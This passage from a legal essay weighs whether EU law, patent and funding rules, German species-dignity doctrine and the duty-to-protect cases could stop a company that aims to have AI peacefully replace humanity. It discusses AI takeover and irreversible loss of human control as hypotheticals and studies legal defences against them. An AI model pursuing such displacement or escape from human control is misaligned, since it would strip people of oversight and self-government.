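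EU legislation may already have taken much of this freedom away. Once the EU has fully harmonised a matter, states can no longer rely on the treaty's public policy exception. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Germany would have to argue that the Act does not regulate this kind of training. It could cite *Commission v Hungary*, where the Court recognised the states' discretion to define which content harms minors because no EU rules had harmonised that point, even though EU directives already governed broadcasting and online services. The company would reply that the EU legislature chose which AI practices to prohibit and deliberately left the rest lawful.

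None of this helps the resident if Germany does nothing. In *Omega*, the Court held that EU law "does not preclude" a national ban, and the German police law provided only that the authorities "may" act. The French mayors also had the power to ban the shows, and the judges decided only that they had used it lawfully. In each case, an authority had already acted, and someone who wanted the activity to continue challenged it. The resident wants to make an authority act when it hasn't, and would need a different source of law to turn the permission into a duty.

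## Dignity as a limit on biotechnology: the patent and stem cell cases

In *Omega*, EU law let a city ban a game but did not require it to. In biotechnology, the EU legislature went further and wrote dignity-based limits into its own rules. The Biotechnology Directive of 1998 obliges member states to grant patents on inventions that use biological material, but bars patents on those that use human beings in certain ways. The Court of Justice has applied these limits to embryos a few days old, so the resident might hope that the limits protect more than identifiable people.

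### The Dutch challenge to the directive

In October 1998, the Netherlands asked the Court to annul the directive. Its parliament had requested the action because of opposition there to the genetic manipulation of animals and plants. One of the government's six arguments concerned dignity. The directive allows patents on elements isolated from the human body, such as gene sequences, and the government argued that this reduces living human matter to a means to an end.

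In *Netherlands v Parliament and Council* (2001), the Court of Justice accepted that it must check EU legislation against the fundamental right to dignity, but found that this directive complied and dismissed the action. The European Patent Office's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities* (2002), an abridged reprint, gives the reasons. Nobody can patent the human body at any stage of its development, or a gene just by discovering it. An inventor must combine the natural element with a technical process that isolates or produces it for industrial use.

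Article 6 of the directive also rules out patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to "ordre public" (roughly, public policy) or morality. Its examples include cloning human beings, changing the genetic identity people pass on to their descendants, and using human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. Under Recital 38, the list is not exhaustive, and processes whose use offends against human dignity are also unpatentable. The Court concluded that under these rules the human body "remains unavailable and inalienable", so no one can own it.

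The Netherlands also objected that the directive did not require anyone to check whether donors had consented. The Court called this objection misplaced because the directive covers only the grant of patents, not the research beforehand or the use of patented products afterwards. This weakens the position of the resident, who wants to stop the company's work whether or not it is patented.

### *Brüstle*: a wide definition of the embryo

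Oliver Brüstle held a German patent, filed in 1997, on immature nerve cells and ways of making them from human embryonic stem cells. Doctors might one day transplant such cells into people with Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace objected to the commercialisation of the human body and asked the German courts to annul the patent. The Federal Patent Court annulled it for cells made from human embryonic stem cells. On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive means by "human embryo".

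Bot (2011) noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* that the Court had never had to interpret the exclusion for industrial and commercial uses of embryos. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Advocate General considers the meaning of the term ‘human embryos’*, he thought the directive's principle of dignity applies from fertilisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union reported that he objected to industrial uses of embryonic stem cells because they would treat embryos "as a simple base material".

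The judges largely agreed with him. In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), the Court of Justice gave "human embryo" a single meaning for the whole EU, because inventors might otherwise apply for patents in whichever state had the narrowest definition. It declined to consider medical or ethical questions. It inferred from the directive's context and aim that the legislature had meant to exclude any patent that could affect respect for human dignity, and so it interpreted "human embryo" broadly.

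Under that definition, every fertilised human egg is an embryo. So is an unfertilised egg if scientists have transplanted the nucleus of a mature cell into it, the first step in cloning, or stimulated it to divide without sperm, a technique called parthenogenesis. The Court understood from the parties' submissions that each of these eggs could begin developing into a human being.

The Court also held that the exclusion covered the use of embryos for scientific research, because a patent implies commercial exploitation. Only therapeutic or diagnostic uses that benefit the embryo itself remained patentable. The exclusion applied even if the patent did not mention embryos, as long as the invention required somebody to destroy one, including long beforehand. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, skilful drafting would make the exclusion redundant.

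The ruling proved less severe in Germany than it looked. BioNews reports that the Federal Court of Justice let an amended version of Brüstle's patent proceed because the stem cells could not develop into a human being on their own. De Coster adds in *The patentability of stem cells* that the German judges considered it enough that such cells can be derived without destroying the embryo.

### *International Stem Cell Corporation*: a narrower one

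Relying on *Brüstle*, the British patent office then refused two applications from International Stem Cell Corporation, one for stem cells made by parthenogenesis and one for synthetic corneas grown from those cells. The company replied that its eggs could never become people. The High Court in London agreed that, on current knowledge, the eggs develop for only about five days and cannot come to term, because they lack paternal DNA. It also thought that refusing patents on them struck no balance at all between biotechnology research and dignity.

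In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an unfertilised egg counts as an embryo only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being", and that starting to divide is not enough. National courts must decide whether an egg has this capacity based on knowledge that international medical science has sufficiently tried and tested. The judges considered the egg without further genetic engineering because the company had amended its applications to exclude that.

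Minssen and Nordberg describe the ruling as a crucial limitation of *Brüstle*. The Court had included these eggs in 2011 because the submissions it received suggested that they could become human beings, but by 2014 everyone who made submissions accepted that they could not. The Court did not say that dignity had become less important.

### What the rulings forbid

The rulings forbid only patents. According to recital 14 of the directive, a patent allows its holder to stop others from exploiting the invention commercially but does not authorise the holder to carry it out. A company without a patent and its competitors may still do the work if no other law prohibits it. Refusing a patent may discourage investors, since the legislature assumed that genetic engineering could be profitable only with adequate legal protection. But a company that intends to replace humanity can keep its methods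 secret and may not need a patent.

Embryo research is illegal only where a parliament has passed a law against it. In 1990, Germany made it a crime to use human embryos for anything other than their preservation. A 2002 German law prohibits importing and using embryonic stem cells, but allows authorities to approve exceptions for important research. According to a 2014 European Commission count, 18 of the 28 member states permitted research on human embryonic stem cells under conditions, three prohibited it and the others had no specific law. *Brüstle* did not require any member state to change these rules.

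The patent exclusions come from express wording in the directive, and little in these cases suggests that dignity alone could have supplied the prohibition. In *Brüstle*, the judges used dignity, which they took from the directive's recitals, to decide how widely to read "human embryo". They did not cite Article 1 of the Charter, although the Charter had been binding for almost two years. The resident could make a similar argument only about an existing rule on AI containing a word that a court could read widely.

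### "One of Us": asking the EU to stop paying

Some campaigners thought *Brüstle* had established much more. They organised a European citizens' initiative, a procedure by which at least a million EU citizens from a quarter of the member states can invite the Commission to propose a law. Their initiative, "One of Us", asked for legal protection of the dignity, life and integrity of every human being from conception. It collected 1,721,626 signatures, more than a third of them in Italy.

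The organisers of the European Citizens' Initiative "One of us" wanted the EU to stop funding activities that destroy human embryos or presuppose their destruction, including research on embryonic stem cells and abortion services in developing countries. The European Commission refused to propose any new law in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative "One of us"* (2014). It replied that *Brüstle* was about patents and did not settle whether scientists may do such research or whether the EU may fund it.

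It also described a "triple lock" on research money. Projects had to obey the law of the country where they took place and pass scientific and ethical review. Scientists also could not use EU money to destroy embryos or create new stem cell lines, so the EU had already met one of the organisers' demands. The remaining dispute over research was about work on existing cell lines, which the Commission wanted to keep funding because it might lead to treatments.

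The organisers sued the Commission and lost, then lost again on appeal. In *European Citizens' Initiative One of Us and others v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union found no manifest error in the Commission's assessment, which had taken into account both the right to life and dignity of embryos and the needs of research into diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes. On appeal, in *Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an initiative invites the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. The Commission decides whether to propose a law, unless EU law already requires it to.

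Parol (2024), in *The European Citizens' Initiative "One of Us"*, notes that the judges rejected the organisers' view that *Brüstle* had given the embryo the characteristics of a human person. The judges added that *Brüstle* had not ruled that the EU could never fund research using embryos. They also considered it irrelevant that the Commission had not defined the embryo's legal status. Parol concludes that protecting life before birth remains a matter for the member states, while the EU may take its own ethical position on what it funds.

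The General Court's reasoning is a problem for the view that dignity always outweighs objections to a ban. Dignity is supposed to be absolute, yet the Commission weighed the dignity of embryos against the hope of new treatments, and the judges accepted this. They were looking only for manifest errors, and no institution had decided that embryos hold dignity in the full sense that a born person does. No EU court has decided that humankind holds dignity either. If a court took the dignity of humankind into account without deciding whether humankind holds it, the court might well let the legislature weigh that dignity against the cures that advanced AI could bring.

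A campaign against the company could still use the same procedure. With enough valid signatures, its organisers could put their case to the Commission and at a public hearing in the European Parliament, and the Commission would have to give reasons for its answer. The judgment discussed in *The Commission’s ‘Communication’ on a Successful European Citizens’ Initiative* (Vogiatzis, 2020) left the final choice with the Commission, so the resident could force it to propose a ban only by showing that EU law obliges it to do so.

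### Humankind, or human life at its start?

The patent rules can reasonably be read as protecting humankind. The directive makes "the human body" unpatentable regardless of whose body it is, and a donor's consent does not make an embryo patentable. The ban on patenting changes to the germ line (the genetic material that people pass on to their children) refers to the "genetic identity of human beings", which sounds like something people share. Recital 38 also lists making chimeras from human and animal cells as an offence against dignity. It is hard to name an individual whom that rule protects, and easier to say that the legislature wanted to keep the boundary of the species intact.

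On the other view, the cases protect individual human life at its earliest stage. Recital 16, which the Court quoted in *Brüstle*, refers to the dignity and integrity "of the person". The exception for treatments that are useful to the embryo makes most sense if the embryo has interests of its own. The 2014 ruling is stronger evidence. The Court left unfertilised human eggs that had begun to divide out of the exclusion from patenting because no individual could develop from them. Such eggs are as human in origin as any other, so the Court could have kept them within the exclusion if it had been protecting human biological material in general.

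The individual view better explains the Court's rulings on embryos, although after *Puppinck* we cannot conclude that the Court has recognised the embryo as a person. The rules on chimeras and the germ line fit the collective view better, but the judges in these cases mentioned them only in passing and never had to explain whom the rules protect.

Even a court that adopted the collective view would need further reasons to apply these rules to the company. The rules stop people from owning the human body, using it as raw material or altering the genes it passes on. Peacefully replacing humanity would involve none of these things.

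### What would take the embryo's place?

To apply *Brüstle* to AI, a lawyer must identify a counterpart to the embryo, which the law protected. The AI system does not fit, because the resident regards it as the threat. The lawyer might instead point to the people whose writing developers use to train the system. These people supply the base material for their own replacement, a complaint similar to Bot's, but copying their writing does not destroy them.

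The most plausible candidate is humanity itself, which the system would displace once it was running. This reverses the order of events in *Brüstle*, where somebody had to destroy an embryo before the invention could exist, and a court could establish from the method of production whether this had happened. The displacement of humanity would come after the invention, if at all, so a court would have to predict whether it would happen. The judges' remark that it does not matter how long ago the destruction occurred applies only to past destruction.

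The capacity test of 2014 may be an unreliable way to make that prediction about AI. A court could ask whether, in the light of well-tested science, a system has the inherent capacity to displace humanity. But the Court assessed the egg without further engineering, whereas developers regularly retrain AI systems, connect them to tools and run many copies together, so a system that was harmless at the time of the hearing might not remain harmless.

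Uncertainty would also have different consequences. The capacity test identifies what deserves protection, so if science shows no capacity to become a human being, the applicant gets the patent. With AI, the same test would identify a danger, so requiring well-tested proof of capacity would favour the company until the danger was well established, which is the opposite of what Druzin and colleagues want from the precautionary principle.

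### Patents and grants for systems meant to displace people

Existing law could still exclude such systems from patenting without treating software as an "embryo". The Biotechnology Directive would not apply, since an AI system is not normally a biotechnological invention. But the European Patent Convention, a separate treaty that all EU member states have joined, bars patents on inventions in any technical field if their commercial exploitation would be contrary to "ordre public" or morality. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows such exclusions, including to protect human life or health.

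A patent office could easily refuse a patent on a machine for killing everyone. It would probably also refuse one on a machine designed so that no human could ever overrule it. For a system meant to replace humanity peacefully, the office would have to decide whether ending humanity without wronging anyone is contrary to "ordre public". In *Netherlands v Parliament and Council*, the Court accepted that national authorities have wide room to apply this standard in their own social and cultural context, so patent offices in different countries might disagree.

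The company would probably apply for a patent on a training method or a chip design and say nothing about replacing people. Under *Brüstle*, applicants cannot avoid the exclusion through clever drafting, but only where carrying out the invention requires destroying an embryo. The German judges let Brüstle keep his amended patent partly because there was a harmless way to obtain the cells, and the company could similarly argue that its method has harmless uses.

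A funding exclusion would be simpler because it could apply to a project's purpose. The rules for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, barred funding for research aimed at reproductive cloning, research intended to make heritable changes to the human genome, and the creation of embryos solely for research. The legislature could also exclude research intended to produce AI systems that displace humanity. It would not need to prove that the research was dangerous or would succeed, since the existing exclusions depend on what researchers are trying to do.

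The resident would also have a better argument against an EU grant to the company than against a private project, because the Charter always binds the EU institutions. The Commission acknowledged in its reply to "One of Us" that all EU spending must respect human dignity. The resident would still have to show that the project violated dignity and find a way to bring the case, and a court might again look only for manifest errors.

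The company could avoid such an exclusion by relying on private investors, but if it needed EU money, national bans would also matter. Under the Horizon 2020 rules, the EU could not fund an activity in a member state that prohibited it, or anywhere if every member state prohibited it. If a similar rule applied to AI, a German ban would end EU funding for the project in Germany, but the company could still apply for a grant to do the same work in a state that allowed it.

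## The dignity of the human species in German constitutional law

In a 1992 case about a horror film, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court wrote that dignity belongs to human beings as a species as well as to each individual. This idea of species dignity (*Gattungswürde*) is the closest thing in European law to a bar on replacing humanity, because it might apply even if no individual has grounds for complaint. The EU's courts have never decided whether humankind can hold dignity.

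### Article 1 and the object formula

Article 1 of the Basic Law begins with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges all state authority to respect and protect that dignity. Parliament can change most of the constitution with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1. So if Article 1 did protect humankind from replacement, Parliament could never legalise the company's project by amending the constitution. Because Article 1 binds the state, the resident would have to sue the German state over its duty to protect.

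The drafters of the 1949 Basic Law had Nazi crimes in mind and left dignity undefined, so German lawyers have mostly defined it by identifying violations. Hufen (2020), in *Staatsrecht II*, a textbook on fundamental rights, jokes that we do not know what human dignity is but know exactly when someone has infringed it. The usual test is the object formula, which the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig published in a 1958 commentary. Under this test, anyone who degrades "the concrete human being" to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity violates that person's dignity. In the next lines, which Hufen also quotes, Dürig complains about the technical vocabulary of a materialistic age and writes that once people have become things, others can register, liquidate, brainwash or replace them.

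Dürig was writing about a particular person whom somebody treats as interchangeable. A lawyer for the resident would emphasize the words "replace" and "interchangeable", but people who live full lives while machines gradually take over the work have not been treated that way, even if no generation comes after them.

Taken literally, the formula also covers far too much. In *Die versprochene Menschenwürde* ("The Promised Human Dignity"), the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann (1993) objects that people constantly use one another as means, for instance when they take a taxi or have their hair cut. The formula also covers too little, because someone who torments a victim out of pure hatred violates dignity without using the victim for any further purpose. The Constitutional Court has partly conceded that the formula is too broad. It wrote in a case on telephone tapping that people are often mere objects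 of social developments and of the law, and that this alone does not violate their dignity, as the legal philosopher Horst Dreier recalled in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2001).

According to Hufen, treatment violates dignity only if it denies a person's worth as such, and most German lawyers hold that nothing can justify such a violation. He sees no reason to give up this absolute protection as long as courts confine it to really grave cases. If a court added the gradual displacement of humanity to those cases, it would broaden a right that German law can keep absolute because it applies so narrowly.

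### A horror film and one sentence about the species

In *The Evil Dead*, five people staying in a forest cabin play a tape of incantations. All but one turn into possessed creatures, and they try to destroy one another. A German distributor cut the film repeatedly to get an adults-only rating. In 1989, at prosecutors' request, two Munich courts ordered the confiscation of the video cassette. The courts relied on section 131 of the Criminal Code, which punished distributing films that showed cruel violence against humans in a manner that violated human dignity. The higher court thought that zombies counted as humans, since the characters remained the same individuals after their transformation.

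The distributor complained to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the film showed violence only against humanoid beings and violated no specific person's dignity, least of all that of viewers who had chosen to watch.

Species dignity rests on a sentence in a 1992 order of the Federal Constitutional Court. The judges had to decide whether the term "human dignity" was precise enough for a criminal law. They repeated the object formula and added that dignity means the dignity of the individual and "also the dignity of human beings as a species" (*Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 20 October 1992*, official English text).

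This can mean that everyone has dignity because they belong to the species, or that the species has a dignity of its own. Only the second meaning would help the resident, but the surrounding text fits the first. The judges immediately added that every person has dignity whatever their characteristics, accomplishments or social status, even if their physical or mental state prevents them from acting sensibly.

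A little later, the judges held that a film can violate dignity without degrading any real person. It does so if it is designed to create or reinforce in viewers an attitude that denies the respect owed to all human beings, for instance by offering them sadistic pleasure. (The Federal Administrative Court later used almost the same test against Omega's laser game.) For this step, the judges relied on the wording and context of the criminal provision, and on the worry that such films brutalise their audience and so endanger real people. They never connected it to a dignity of the species, though that would be a natural basis for it.

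The distributor won. The court held that violence on screen does not by itself violate dignity, and that the Munich courts had not shown that the film encouraged viewers to approve of its horrors. The judges thought viewers were more likely to side with the characters who were still human, or to find the film grotesque. They also held that "human" in the Criminal Code meant a biological human being, so parliament would have to write humanoid creatures into the law if it wanted to punish depictions of violence against them. The sentence about the species is not in the order's headnotes and did not affect the outcome. A court that wanted to build on it would have to work out most of what it means.

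### The hijacked airliner

The Constitutional Court also applied the object formula to the Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people's lives. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the Court declared this power void. It reasoned that if the state shot down a hijacked airliner, it would kill innocent passengers and crew as a means of saving others, and so treat them as mere objects of its rescue operation.

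The judges rejected every justification they considered. They called it a preposterous fiction that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. They also rejected the argument that the passengers would probably die soon anyway, because life and dignity deserve the same protection however long a person has left. The minister giving the order would also be largely guessing. A pilots' association had told the Court that information about events on board would be vague at best, even in ideal weather. The judges said that treating the passengers as part of the weapon denied that they were human. The state could not rely on its duty to protect people on the ground either, since it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

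Shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers, or no one, would not have violated human dignity. Attackers are responsible for what they set in motion, and an unmanned aircraft has no dignity. For the same reason, the German state would not violate anyone's dignity by switching off a dangerous AI system.

The judgment helps the resident most on permanent loss of control. The Court described the passengers as people who "can no longer control their life circumstances in a self-determined manner", and it found that the hijackers, too, were treating them as objects. People living under a machine they could never overrule would fit this description. Dependence alone is probably not enough to violate dignity, since the passengers were also about to die and the Court accepts that people are often objects of social developments. The argument relies on the dignity of each person on board,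 so it does not require species dignity.

Some lawyers had argued that individuals must sacrifice their lives if that is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The Court did not decide whether the Basic Law contains such a duty, because hijackers, even political ones, do not threaten the state's existence.

An AI takeover might well do so. If the Court one day recognised the duty, it would accept that a community's survival can matter more than the lives of some of its members, and a defender of the collective reading could use that premise. But the community in question is a state with its legal order, which is much less than humankind. The duty would also bind individuals like the resident without giving them a claim.

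### Cloning, chimeras and the ethics of the species

German writers have discussed species dignity mostly in bioethics, where it is often hard to identify an individual victim. ZPG Ethik's *Kompetenzorientiert Unterrichten im Fach Ethik* (2012), a set of notes for teachers, summarises the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that opponents of chimeras and clones put the species in the place of the missing individual, and that opponents of chimeras apparently also want to keep the species "pure". The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) devoted a section to species dignity in an opinion on human-animal mixed beings.

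Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 bans human cloning for any purpose, the creation of chimeras and hybrids, and artificial changes to the human germ line. Supporters of species dignity can cite the Act as evidence that German law already protects the boundary of the human species. The evidence is weak because a parliament may ban a technique for several reasons, including the danger a failed experiment poses to the child.

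In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas asked what would change if parents could choose their children's genes. People normally regard their inborn nature as something that nobody made. A woman whose parents had designed her talents would find their intentions built into her body, and she could not contest them as she could contest her upbringing. Habermas feared that she might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. Modern morality assumes that people see themselves as the authors of their own lives and one another as equals. He concluded that it therefore depends on an "ethics of the species", a shared understanding of what kind of beings humans are. Genetic enhancement could undermine that understanding. He accepted gene therapy for severe illnesses, where one can assume that the child would agree.

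Habermas's worry applies quite easily to loss of control, because a generation that irrevocably hands government to machines also fixes the terms on which its descendants will live, and they cannot argue with the decision either. The worry applies less well to the end of humanity, because Habermas was concerned about relations between persons, and without persons there are no relations to distort.

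Habermas also kept his ethics apart from the law of human dignity, which in his view protects people who have been born and who recognise one another as equals. His theory gives a parliament reasons to legislate but no rule for a judge to enforce. Thomalla, in *Über die Abhängigkeit bioethischer Positionen von ihren jeweiligen Leitbegriffen*, argues that each side in this debate depends on its own basic concepts, and that nobody should exclude a position merely because it rests on metaphysics. That is fair in philosophy, but a court in a state without an official creed has less freedom to rely on such positions. Hufen objects that lawyers who give the newly fertilised egg full dignity turn a religious or philosophical conviction into constitutional law and impose it on people who do not share it.

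### The case against a collective dignity

Article 1 protects each person against the community, and a dignity of the species could reverse this. If dignity belongs to humankind, a state could mistreat a particular person without violating it, as long as humankind carried on. The state could also restrict people in the name of what is worthy of their species. Hufen lists German cases in which courts upheld bans on peep shows and women's mud wrestling on grounds of dignity, and explains that many lawyers think nobody can waive their dignity. Dreier objects that the courts in such cases found violations of the dignity of people who said they did not feel violated, and so took away each person's power to decide what offends their own dignity. In his essay *Die Tyrannei der Würde* ("The Tyranny of Dignity"), the legal philosopher Ulfrid Neumann criticizes the concept.

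How much this objection matters for AI depends on how a court applied the idea. An order that stops a company from building a machine restricts its engineers but hardly degrades them. The objection would be decisive, however, against an argument that the dignity of the species obliges people to have children.

A second difficulty is that a collective dignity has no clear holder. In Hufen's account, only natural persons hold dignity, and states, companies, associations, animals and nature do not. Humankind has no parliament or representative, so anyone who goes to court on its behalf presents their own view of what it needs. The company's founders are also members of the species, and they think it should make way. Even if an objective norm needs no holder, as a supporter could argue and the film case suggests, somebody must decide what the norm requires, and without a holder to ask, the judges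 would have to decide alone.

Critics also object that species dignity turns a biological category into a value. Humans share a common descent, but it does not follow that their species ought to remain unmixed or last forever. Defenders traditionally reply that humans are special because of their reason and moral freedom. Hufen quotes Kant's remark that "humanity itself is a dignity". Kant meant the rational nature in each person, not the human population, although the remark sounds like a statement of species dignity.

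This reply is risky for the resident. If humanity's worth comes from reason, the company can say that its system also reasons and will carry on what was valuable about us. The resident can exclude the machine by basing that worth on descent instead, but then has to explain why descent matters so much. Hofmann noticed that German legal writers who base dignity on reason have a related problem with people who cannot reason. They appeal to the abilities of the species, even though they insist that only the dignity of the individual counts.

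Some critics mainly object that the word shuts down argument, the complaint Rueda and colleagues recalled. Birnbacher adds that people often invoke the word when they feel a strong aversion but lack sound reasons for it. In *Menschenwürde*, Dahl (2010) observes that opponents have used the word against nearly every new biomedical technique, from cloning to pills that improve mental performance.

Dreier also objects that once someone has successfully brought an issue under Article 1, counter-arguments no longer count, and even a parliament with the votes to amend the constitution can do nothing. He made fun of a person who went through three courts because official letters spelled the "ö" in their name as "oe". But he also worried about lawyers who think that dignity gives clear answers to epochal developments in society, technology and science. For these, he wrote, the coin of dignity may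 be too large. Machines replacing humanity would be such a development. One can reply that a majority should not be free to decide to end humanity. However, if the judges misread Article 1, parliament could not correct them by amending it.

### Dignity as a promise

Hofmann, by contrast, argues that dignity in law is a relation between people. It arises when they recognise one another's claims to respect, and it cannot exist apart from a concrete community. He therefore rejects, as accounts of dignity in law, both German theories that treat it as an endowment from God or nature and those that treat it as an achievement of people who form an identity of their own. In Article 1, the German people promised to recognise one another as equally free and worthy members of their community, and they founded their state on that promise. Hofmann compares this promise to the collective oaths that medieval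 townspeople repeated every year.

The promise extends to foreigners in Germany. It also covers people whose mental illness prevents them from making moral decisions, because nobody may claim the power to deny another person's status. But in principle it does not cover those who do not yet belong to the community. The law may protect an embryo, but the embryo cannot claim respect. The only question under Article 1 is what protection people owe to unborn life for the sake of their own self-respect. Hofmann therefore thinks dignity settles far less about reproductive technology than the public debate assumed.

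On this theory, it would be very hard to argue that Article 1 guarantees humanity's continued existence, because future generations have not joined the community and humankind as a whole has never formed one. Hofmann writes that only a politically united humankind could enact dignity as a truly universal legal principle.

The authorship version is stronger, because the promise was about a shared political life, and citizens abandon that life if they give every decision to a machine they can never overrule. Self-respect arguably forbids this. But people who have exchanged a promise can normally release one another from it. If everyone in Germany agreed to the handover, it is not obvious who could still hold them to the promise.

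### What German jurists have written about AI

Paul Kirchhof, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, comes close to the authorship version in his essay *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). He argues that humans must keep their mastery over machines for the sake of their freedom, and must always be able to slow down, redirect or end every technical process they have started. A driver need not understand how a car works, but nobody would allow a car on the road without a steering wheel and brakes. By that standard, a machine that nobody can stop should never go into operation.

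However, Kirchhof sets conditions for how people design and use machines, and he wants technical progress and human mastery to advance together. He also doubts that machines could take over, since he thinks apparent rule by a machine is always rule by some human, such as the programmer or the programmer's client. He thought in 2020 that an algorithm could not get beyond past experience, but that part of his essay soon became outdated.

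Georg Ress, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, takes the danger more seriously. Ress (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für das Europarecht und Völkerrecht*, quotes an open letter on whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us, and says that nobody should dismiss such warnings. He calls for binding international rules and a United Nations organisation to supervise them. But he also thinks that if machines became conscious, the law would probably have to recognise them as legal subjects with limited capacity, and that they might take part in making law or develop their own legal system beside the human one. This suggests that he does not think dignity already forbids sharing authority with machines.

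The German Ethics Council's opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), holds that machines cannot bear responsibility and that people should delegate tasks to them only in ways that extend human authorship. This again resembles the authorship version, but the Council was advising on fields such as medicine and schools. All of these arguments lead to control, supervision and new rules rather than a ban on developing AI, and they do not depend on a dignity of the species.

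### Peaceful replacement

The resident needs to invoke species dignity only against peaceful replacement, and perhaps not against every stage of it. If people hand over government in a way that their descendants cannot reverse, each descendant lives under an authority they never accepted and could complain on their own behalf. If the descendants can reverse the handover, humanity has not lost control. Species dignity is needed only for the final stage, when the last generation is free and well treated but has no children.

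Even if a court accepted that humankind has its own dignity, it would have to explain why dying out violates it. A person's natural death does not violate their dignity. Hofmann insists that the guarantee of dignity is distinct from the protection of life, and Hufen warns that not every interference with life is an interference with dignity. By analogy, if humankind governed itself to the end and died out peacefully, its dignity would not have been violated. The resident would need a right to life for the species, but Article 2 of the Basic Law gives that right to each person.

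The resident's best answer is probably to rely on Dürig. The company plans to replace humankind with something that does the same work better, and so treats it as an interchangeable quantity. As in *Omega*, nobody would have to prove any further harm. But the argument would not apply if humankind were gradually replaced without anyone planning it. The argument also substitutes a whole species for Dürig's "concrete human being", and one sentence in a case about a horror film is the main authority for that substitution.

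The state also could not fully enforce a right of the species to continue. Even if it banned the company's project, people could still decide not to have children. To prevent that, the state would have to force them to reproduce, which would use them as a means of preserving the species, and the object formula forbids this. German law could therefore accept species dignity only in a limited form that supports prohibitions on companies but never obliges anyone to keep humanity going. A parliament could reasonably cite this limited form as a reason for banning the project. The resident, however, wants a court to order the ban, which would require judges to create a constitutional rule that no parliament could later amend.

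## Courts asked to stop dangerous technology: the Kalkar reactor, the Large Hadron Collider and the Swiss climate case

If the company's system might kill everyone, it might kill the resident. The resident can therefore invoke the right to life, without relying on species dignity, and ask a court to make the state prevent this. Judges have heard similar requests about a nuclear reactor, a particle accelerator and climate change. Such a claim would not work against peaceful replacement, and it would cover permanent loss of control only if that harmed people's lives, health or private lives.

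### How a right becomes a duty to protect

Article 2 of Germany's Basic Law gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity, and German judges derive the state's duty to protect from it. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) explained in its Large Hadron Collider decision that public authorities must protect endangered lives, especially against unlawful interference by third parties, a category that would include a private AI company.

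The duty leaves the government a lot of discretion. The Court finds a breach only if the authorities have done nothing, or if their measures are wholly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of what is needed. The resident cannot win just by showing that a stricter law would be safer.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges described a similar duty under the European Convention, based on the rights to life (Article 2) and to private and family life (Article 8). States must regulate how dangerous activities start, operate and come under supervision, and they must enforce the rules. This applies to private industry and to risks that have not yet harmed anyone. A claimant need not prove that the harm would never have happened if the state had acted. It is enough that the state failed to take reasonable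 measures with a real prospect of preventing or reducing it. But the state chooses the means, and judges may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. (Article 2 of the EU Charter also protects life, within the Charter's limited reach.)

### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders produce plutonium, which can fuel further reactors but is extremely dangerous. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked and lost. On appeal, the higher administrative court in Münster thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of the 1977 decision, the court believed the Act breached the separation of powers, parliamentary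 democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed fast breeders. The court referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear power, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had decided this when it passed the Act, and it did not have to declare expressly that it accepted the risks of fast breeders. Nobody could yet know whether the technology would prove useful or harmful. The judges held that courts in that situation should not substitute their own assessment for that of parliament and the government, "because legal criteria for such decisions do not exist".

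The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges approved of this open wording because safety standards would rise as knowledge grew. They read the Act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability had to be. However, the authorities could grant a licence without being absolutely certain that there would be no future damage. Lawyers call this remaining risk the residual risk. The German Federal Constitutional Court repeated in 2010 that citizens have to bear it, because a society that relies on science and technology cannot escape uncertainty beyond the limits of human knowledge.

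*Kalkar* also partly supports the resident's case. Under the ruling, parliament may have to re-examine a decision if unforeseen developments undermine the basis on which it was made, and where reasonable doubts are possible, every branch of the state must try to recognise dangers in time. A legislature that last considered AI when systems could do much less would arguably have to re-examine the issue. But the judges left it to the political branches to decide whether a danger had become probable enough to require action.

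The rule that parliament must decide fundamental questions is of limited use for stopping AI development. It applied in Kalkar because the state was licensing the reactor under a statute. A company does not normally need a statute to train an AI system, since people may do what the law does not forbid. If parliament passes no law, the company may continue.

The Kalkar reactor never operated. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished it in 1985, but the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power and the plant could not get its operating licence. The farmer's court case had not stopped the reactor, but the project ended in March 1991 for political reasons.

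### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva, run by CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. It smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Under one theory of gravity, these collisions might create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the black holes could grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years.

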